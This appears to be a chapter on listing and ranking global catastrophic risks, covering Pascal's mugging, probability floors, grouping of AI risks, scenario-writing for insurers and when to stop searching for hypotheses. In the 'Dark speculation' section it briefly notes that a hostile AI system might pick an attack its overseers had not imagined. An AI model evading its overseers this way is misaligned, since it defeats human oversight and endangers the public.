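*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a well-known illustration of the argument about unlimited harm. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, by promising to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000, so the promise is worth a tenth of a livre to him and he refuses. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which Pascal thinks even less likely because he doubts that the man has so much money.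 Larger promises will not persuade Pascal as long as the probability he assigns to them falls at least as fast as they grow.

The mugger next claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal would give up the equivalent of one day for an expected 100 days, and he values every extra day equally, so he hands over the wallet.

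Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, which explained why the probability of a catastrophe may not fall as fast as the number of victims grows. One formal version of Occam's razor makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With a third arrow, the result is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion levels high. Each added arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by far more.

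A list of real catastrophes is less exposed to this problem if it counts only people alive today. Eight billion deaths at Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion amount to less than a millionth of an expected death. The problem returns if the list includes future generations. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion lives. The same probability would then mean an expected loss of one life, and assuming settlements on other planets could make that figure arbitrarily large.

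### Floors, caps and penalties

The simplest reply is to ignore everything below a fixed probability. The UK's old floor of 1 in 100,000 a year would have excluded the mugger's threat. But whether a hypothesis passes depends on how finely it is divided. Suppose the chance that a dangerous germ escapes from a laboratory is 1 in 10,000 a year, and an analyst splits this hypothesis into equally likely variants, one for each laboratory. If there are more than ten laboratories, each variant falls below the floor, even though the overall chance of an escape is the same.

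| Equal variants | Probability of each | Passes a floor of 1 in 100,000? | Total probability left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Just | 1 in 10,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 110,000 | No | None |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | No | None |

Every row describes the same danger. An analyst could also cheat in the other direction, by combining a thousand unrelated stories into "accidents with new technology" until their total probability passed the floor. A better rule is to add up the probabilities of all the catastrophes that a single response would prevent and compare the total with the floor. Stricter rules for all laboratories would cover all 1,000 variants, so officials should count those variants together. They would still have to judge which variants the response covers, and they would need a probability for each one.

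Another reply is to cap the harm, so that all catastrophes beyond some limit count as equally bad. This stops Pascal's mugger, but it also ignores large differences between catastrophes above the limit, as the top score on the UK's risk grid does.

Yudkowsky later discussed a penalty on the probability itself, based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the probability that Pascal is one of them should fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake. If the mugger multiplies the lives by a thousand, the penalty divides the probability by a thousand. The expected value stays the same, and only the strength of the mugger's evidence matters. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called the resulting state of mind odd and unsatisfactory, but he could see no better starting point than this penalty combined with one for complexity.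 Whatever its merits as a theory of probability, the penalty agrees with the demand for positive support, which implies that a story should not move up the list just because somebody has added more victims.

Under Hansson's test of alternative effects, the mugger's promise cancels out against an opposite story, such as another magician rewarding Pascal for keeping his wallet, only if Pascal has no more reason to believe one story than the other. The mugger's word gives Pascal some evidence, though very weak. If it makes the mugger's story just 1% likelier than the opposite one, the difference in probability is 1 in a quintillion (10¹⁸). Multiplied by 1,000 quadrillion days, that is one expected day, exactly the value of the wallet. If the mugger made his promise ten times larger, Pascal would hand the wallet over again.

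The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* replies instead that working to prevent real catastrophes is more like voting than like paying the mugger. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but voters understand how votes produce a result, and nobody calls them victims of a mugging. The comparison holds for engineered pandemics, which have a known mechanism and which even the sceptical superforecasters took seriously. It doesn't help with a story whose only support is that nobody can be certain it is false. For such a story, "1 in 10 quadrillion" isn't an estimate of anything, and Pascal's mistake was to produce a number like that on demand and then multiply by it.

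### From 1,725 risks to 24 groups

A more practical answer to the worry about endless supply is to sort the hypotheses into kinds. Peter Slattery and colleagues did this for AI in their AI Risk Repository. Saeri and colleagues, who used the result for their survey of experts, report that the repository brought together 74 existing frameworks containing 1,725 risks, and that most of these fitted into 24 groups. An expert who spent five minutes on each risk would need 144 hours to rate them all, but could rate the 24 groups in two. A grouped list also changes less as people think of new risks. For example, another way to commit fraud with AI probably wouldn't require a new group.

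However, the groups are partly a matter of choice. If an AI model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the case belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the group that seemed most relevant, so a different team could have produced different totals.

Unfamiliar dangers can also be listed but left out of the ranking. One of the 24 groups concerned harm to AI systems themselves. None of the ten areas of harm on the survey's scale included AI systems as possible victims, so the organisers told the experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a judgement of the risk, and Saeri and colleagues left the group out of their main chart.

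A repository can contain only what somebody has already published, whereas horizon scanning is meant to find what the published lists have missed. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe it as a form of structured elicitation in which people from different fields pool information about emerging issues, then check and sort it together. Typically, each participant proposes a few little-known issues, and everyone scores them privately before and after a discussion, much as in the IDEA protocol.

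Scans of this kind are a good way to bring a neglected issue to people outside one specialty, but they don't show how many issues remain to be found. A 2017 scan of biological engineering ended with 20 issues, and so did a larger one in 2020 with 38 participants. That number reflects how long a list readers will tolerate more than how many new issues there were.

### Many causes, fewer broken systems

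Shahar Avin and colleagues, in a chapter of the same anthology, propose grouping catastrophes by what they damage instead of by what causes them. They break each scenario into three parts: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent or limit it. The table applies this to five scenarios.

| Scenario | What fails | How it spreads | What prevention would need |
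|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Food supply, for lack of sunlight | Dust in the air | A way to deflect the asteroid |
| Volcanic super-eruption | Food supply, for lack of sunlight | Particles in the air | Nobody knows how |
| Nuclear war | Food supply, for lack of sunlight | Smoke in the air | Disarmament or restraint |
| Natural pandemic | Human health | Infection and travel | Surveillance of animal diseases |
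| Pandemic from a laboratory | Human health | Infection and travel | Safer laboratories |

The first three scenarios have unrelated causes, but all of them could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider ways of producing food without sunlight, which could help after any of the three.

Grouping also reduces the need for probabilities, because the best-understood cause can be enough to justify a programme. Suppose a food programme would save 50 million people after a super-eruption, and geologists put the chance of one during the programme's lifetime at 1 in 10,000. The programme would save an expected 5,000 lives from eruptions alone. If that justifies its price, officials don't need to know the chance of a nuclear war, because any help the programme gave after a war would be an extra benefit.

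But catastrophes that damage the same system may still need different responses. A country would still have its factories, ports and power stations after an eruption on another continent, but after a nuclear war it might have lost the plants that were supposed to make the food. The number of lives saved might then fall from 50 million to 5 million. British planners had good reasons to group all airborne diseases with influenza, but COVID-19 differed from influenza in an important way. Officials therefore need to check a shared response against each cause, which restores some of the work that grouping was meant to avoid.

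Different catastrophes share preventive measures even less often than they share responses. The last two rows of the table describe the same disease spreading in the same way, but better checks on farm animals will not stop a laboratory leak. Avin and colleagues accept that asking why prevention failed divides a scenario into many finer ones, and did not attempt a full table of such failures. But some of these failures recur. Before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and a regulator of biotechnology or AI could have the same conflict of interest.

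Avin and colleagues also warn that a measure does not deserve priority merely because it addresses several risks, since its cost and effectiveness and the probabilities of those risks still matter. They would also use the classification to look for gaps, by taking a system and a means of spread that nobody has paired and asking whether a catastrophe could involve both. They concede that even searching every combination would not rule out surprises. Such a search would also lengthen the list considerably, since 20 systems, 8 means of spread and 10 kinds of failed prevention give 1,600 combinations.

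### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list is missing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking codes during the Second World War:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of the species turned up exactly once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%, because each of those 12 butterflies would have been a new species if the naturalist had caught it last.

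The estimate depends on repeated, independent samples from a population that stays the same. Nobody can sample catastrophes in this way. People can count descriptions of catastrophes, but these are not independent, because the writers read one another. A danger may appear in 40 reports because 39 writers copied it from the first report. New technology also keeps changing the population of possible catastrophes.

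The formula's result for the AI repository depends on how the analyst groups the risks. If each of the 1,725 risks counts as a separate kind, every kind has appeared exactly once, and the formula puts the chance that the next risk will be of a new kind at 100%. If the kinds are the 24 groups and each contains at least two risks, no kind has appeared exactly once, and the formula puts that chance at zero.

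The method is more useful for small, frequent failures. If a laboratory's last 100 accident reports include 12 types of fault that occurred only once, its safety officer should expect roughly one fault in eight to be of a type not yet on the checklist. This is a good reason to distrust the checklist, but it doesn't show how much harm the new faults would do, and the rarest kinds of catastrophe may be the worst.

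### Dark speculation

An alternative is to invent the missing events deliberately and have someone else price them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for advanced AI. It divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one.

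Their model is an existing exercise. Under US terrorism insurance law, the Treasury gives insurers detailed scenarios of imaginary attacks and asks how much they would lose. One scenario specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction for a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. An insurer can use these details to check which of its clients have buildings in the path of the dust, which it could not do if the scenario were only "a terrorist attack in a big city".

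In the version for AI, an agency writes a story at this level of detail. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds these estimates to the figures for real events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a turning point, where somebody could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. The terrorist's request to the model is one turning point, because a monitoring system could detect it and alert the security services.

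They call the running total the process-knowable risk estimate. Leaving aside slow, continuous losses, it is

expected loss per year = sum of λ × ξ over observed risks + sum of λ × ξ over imagined risks

where λ is the number of events expected per year and ξ is the average loss from each. The figures below are invented.

| Risk | Class | Events per year (λ) | Loss per event (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
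|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large theft of data | Observed | 1 in 2 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Attack on a power grid | Imagined | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Failure of the payments system | Imagined | 1 in 10,000 | $2 trillion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | | | | $1.7 billion |

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but still notices a share, π, of the imagined risk. The analyst's error for each imagined risk is (π − 1) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.2, the analyst misses 80% of the $0.7 billion and estimates a total of $1.14 billion instead of $1.7 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year. The gain from speculation is greatest in the early rounds and smaller if ordinary analysts would soon have thought of the same dangers.

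The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true total. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the underwriters have instead exaggerated the two imagined risks tenfold, the true total is $1.07 billion. The analyst who ignored most of the stories is then $0.07 billion too high, while the agency is $0.63 billion too high. Carpenter and colleagues maintain that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. It may improve the list of scenarios, but this example shows that it can make the estimate worse.

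Their strongest idea is to have writers produce the stories and separate underwriters estimate the probabilities. A novelist who has spent a month on a story about the end of the world is a poor judge of how likely it is, whereas an underwriter with no attachment to the story can give it a probability close to zero. The separation could therefore reduce the influence of vivid stories, a problem the climate storylines could not fully solve. It doesn't help if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. One inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a government would ban or delay a technology. Carpenter and colleagues find that this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

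The procedure doesn't entirely solve the problem of dividing hypotheses either. Carpenter and colleagues add up the losses from successive stories about the same risk in one formula, but average them in the next. If an agency adds the losses from a thousand versions of the attack on the power grid without dividing the probability among them, the total rises a thousandfold, while an average would hardly change. If stories about different risks overlap, the agency also counts the same loss twice.

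The mathematics also assumes that the average loss from an event is finite, which rules out the most extreme forms of Pascal's mugging. It treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues recognise that one successful attack may inspire others and that a failed power grid would damage the financial system. They also point out that if the stories are published, criminals could learn from them and a hostile AI system might choose a kind of attack that its overseers had not imagined. Keeping some stories secret would reduce both dangers but prevent outsiders from correcting those stories.

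Carpenter and colleagues have not tested the procedure on data, and say the best test would be to try it. A trial could show whether the stories lead to useful precautions, but it would not soon show whether the underwriters' probabilities were right, because underwriters lack feedback on unprecedented events, just as other experts do.

### Acting on a suspicion

However long an agency works on its list, it will fail to imagine some events. Steele and Stefánsson ask what a rational person can do about possibilities they cannot describe. They doubt that anyone can reason about a catch-all that covers everything missing from the list, because nobody has access to the complete set of possibilities. But people often suspect that they have overlooked something relevant to a particular decision, especially when the situation is new or complicated. Steele and Stefánsson represent this suspicion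 with a narrower, "subjective" catch-all, which a person can give a probability and a value like any other entry.

Their main example is solar geoengineering, the plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. In this invented version, a minister compares spraying with not spraying and measures the advantage in arbitrary units.

| What happens | Probability | Advantage of spraying |
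|---|---|---|
| Side effects stay small | 60% | +10 |
| Some regions lose rainfall | 30% | +2 |
| Something that nobody has listed | 10% | Unknown |

Spraying is better in both of the listed cases, which together contribute 6.6 units to its expected advantage. The minister may still reasonably refuse if there is a 10% chance of an unlisted outcome and the average effect of such outcomes would be worse than −66. If the minister thought the chance was only 1%, and raised the other two probabilities in proportion, the average effect would have to be worse than about −730. A critic can ask why the minister expects something so bad, and the minister might cite earlier technologies whose unforeseen effects were mostly harmful.

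That record is weak evidence, since unforeseen effects differ greatly. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Nobody could be sure the moth would not become a pest itself, but it destroyed the cactus and did little else. Other animals that Australia introduced to control pests became pests themselves.

Steele and Stefánsson also defend a rule they call Awareness Reflection, under which people's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold once they know more. Suppose a ministry gives a 2% chance to an unlisted disaster from a new technology. It thinks next year's research is equally likely to raise this to 6% or leave it at 2%. The average is 4%, so the ministry should use that now. The rule doesn't apply if the ministry has reason to think its future judgement will be worse, for example because it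 expects a panic.

It is harder to say how people should revise their other probabilities after a discovery. One popular proposal is to keep the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. If floods were three times as likely as earthquakes before the discovery, they should still be three times as likely after it. Steele and Stefánsson argue that no such rule holds in general. Discovering a new family of viruses gives no reason to change that ratio, but discovering the greenhouse effect does, because warming makes some floods more likely and does not affect most earthquakes. A new entry can therefore change the order of the existing entries, so somebody has to check the order after each addition.

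These ideas make the argument from unconceived catastrophes less damaging than it first appears. A government choosing between a vaccine stockpile and a stronger power grid needs to know whether one programme would help more than the other against unlisted dangers, but not how large those dangers are.

Unlisted dangers matter when the options differ in how much they expose people to surprises. They strengthen the case for general reserves and for research on a Disease X, which could help against threats nobody has described. They also count against actions that are new, worldwide and hard to reverse, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. But nobody can calculate how much weight unlisted dangers deserve, and an official could cite them to justify almost any general programme or to block almost any new technology.

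### When to stop looking

A search for hypotheses costs money that could pay for protection, so at some point it has to end. The natural rule is to continue only while

q × G > c

where q is the chance that another round of searching will change the decision, G is the average gain if it does, and c is the cost of the round. Suppose a round costs $200,000 and a better decision would be worth $50 million. Another round is then worthwhile as long as q is above 0.4%.

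In principle, this answers the argument that the supply of hypotheses is endless. There may be no end to them, but most would not change what the government buys. In the earlier choice between vaccines and a general reserve, an added scenario mattered only if its probability was above about 22%. A new possible catastrophe that existing programmes already cover, or that no affordable programme could prevent, can go on the list unranked.

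Estimating q is difficult. If each round had the same chance of success and 50 in a row have changed nothing, q could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that q was below 0.4%, the government would need about 750 fruitless rounds, costing $150 million. The rounds would also have to be independent, but a committee that meets 50 times with the same members will probably keep missing the same things.

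Carpenter and colleagues derive a similar rule for their procedure, under which the agency should commission another story as long as writing and underwriting it costs no more than the expected gain from better estimates, new precautions and keeping its options open. They prove that a best stopping point exists under their assumptions, though the agency may never reach it if technology keeps creating new kinds of danger. If the agency learns about all similar attacks from stories about one kind, the gains shrink and it can stop sooner.

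In practice, an agency has to judge when to stop searching. It can make that judgement easier to challenge by publishing the value of q it has assumed, bringing in people from other fields before concluding that a search will find nothing more, setting a date for the next search, and naming the events that would restart the search sooner, such as an accident of a type not on the list. Carpenter and colleagues treat stopping as reversible, but they admit that closing an institute that does this work would scatter its staff, and rebuilding that expertise could take years.
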